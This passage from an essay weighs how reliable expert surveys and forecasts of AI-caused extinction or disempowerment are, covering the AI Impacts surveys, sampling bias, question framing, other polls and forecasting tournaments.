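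Many researchers are both optimistic and seriously worried. In the 2023 survey, respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, ranging from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as extinction. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% (about a third of all respondents) gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

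Between the last two AI Impacts surveys, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. The mean is well above the median because some researchers gave high estimates. Respondents disagree about policy as well as risk. In the latest survey, 34% said a faster global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% chose the present one.

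AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, so these researchers are not a random sample of people who understand AI. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. In the latest survey, 51% of the people who answered the question put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If only 25% of those who ignored the invitation would have said the same, the figure for everyone invited would be about 28%. The answers also predate the accidents of 2026.

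Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for how it framed its extinction question. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the survey's methods. The latest survey gives some support to each side. The mean answer to the extinction question was 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for all three versions combined. But researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2098. The definitions differ slightly, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of 56 years.

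The extinction question also combines very different outcomes. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, quotes it as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Dalrymple considers disempowerment certain but puts the chance of doom below 5%. He could reasonably answer with a very low or a very high number, depending on whether he thought a comfortable life without influence was as bad as the question implies.

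The Delphi study is more relevant to competition, although it looks only five years ahead. Its experts put competitive dynamics and power centralisation among the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm. They then estimated each risk again, assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, including power centralisation but not competitive dynamics. They apparently thought competition would be easier to manage than power centralisation. However, their definition of catastrophe included any loss above $100 billion, which single hurricanes have caused.

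The Cybernews poll asked the most direct question about the long run, but it had only 103 participants. Even if they were a random sample, the 48.5% figure would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### What the forecasts are worth

Nobody has a track record of forecasting the long-run effects of AGI. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can learn from thousands of past forecasts. If it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance, people have reason to trust her next forecast.

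Waiting will not do much to show whose forecasts of AI disaster are right, and if the disaster is extinction, nobody will be left to compare them. Suppose one group puts the chance of an AI disaster by 2100 at 3% and another puts it at 18%, and an observer considers both equally credible. If no disaster happens by 2100, the observer should raise her confidence in the optimists only from 50% to 54%, because the pessimists also thought a disaster unlikely.

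Forecasts about nearer events partly test the forecasters' judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt both groups' sense of how fast AI improves, but they could still be right about its dangers.

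People who have worked at AI companies also disagree about the risk of human extinction. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former staff of leading companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative.

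Asking many people can cancel out individual errors, but only if they don't all make the same one. AI researchers may share errors because they read many of the same papers and hear the same arguments. In an extreme case of this problem, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers and warned that their answers probably reflect published surveys and how companies trained the models. The answers therefore provide far less evidence than 241 independent forecasts would.

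The surveys are still useful for checking claims about what experts believe. Most of the AI researchers who answered don't consider catastrophe impossible, but most don't expect it either. The percentages are too uncertain to use as measured probabilities in a calculation such as Assadi's lower bound, and they don't cover his three conditions.

Forecasts would be more useful if they concerned events that people can check within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks experts for specific, measurable predictions and scores their accuracy over time, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* describes. It could ask, for example, whether the United States and China will allow inspections of each other's data centres by 2030, or whether labour's share of income will fall below 50% in any large economy. The answers would show which forecasters understand the forces that the five orders depend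 on, though they would not settle what happens over the following thousand years.
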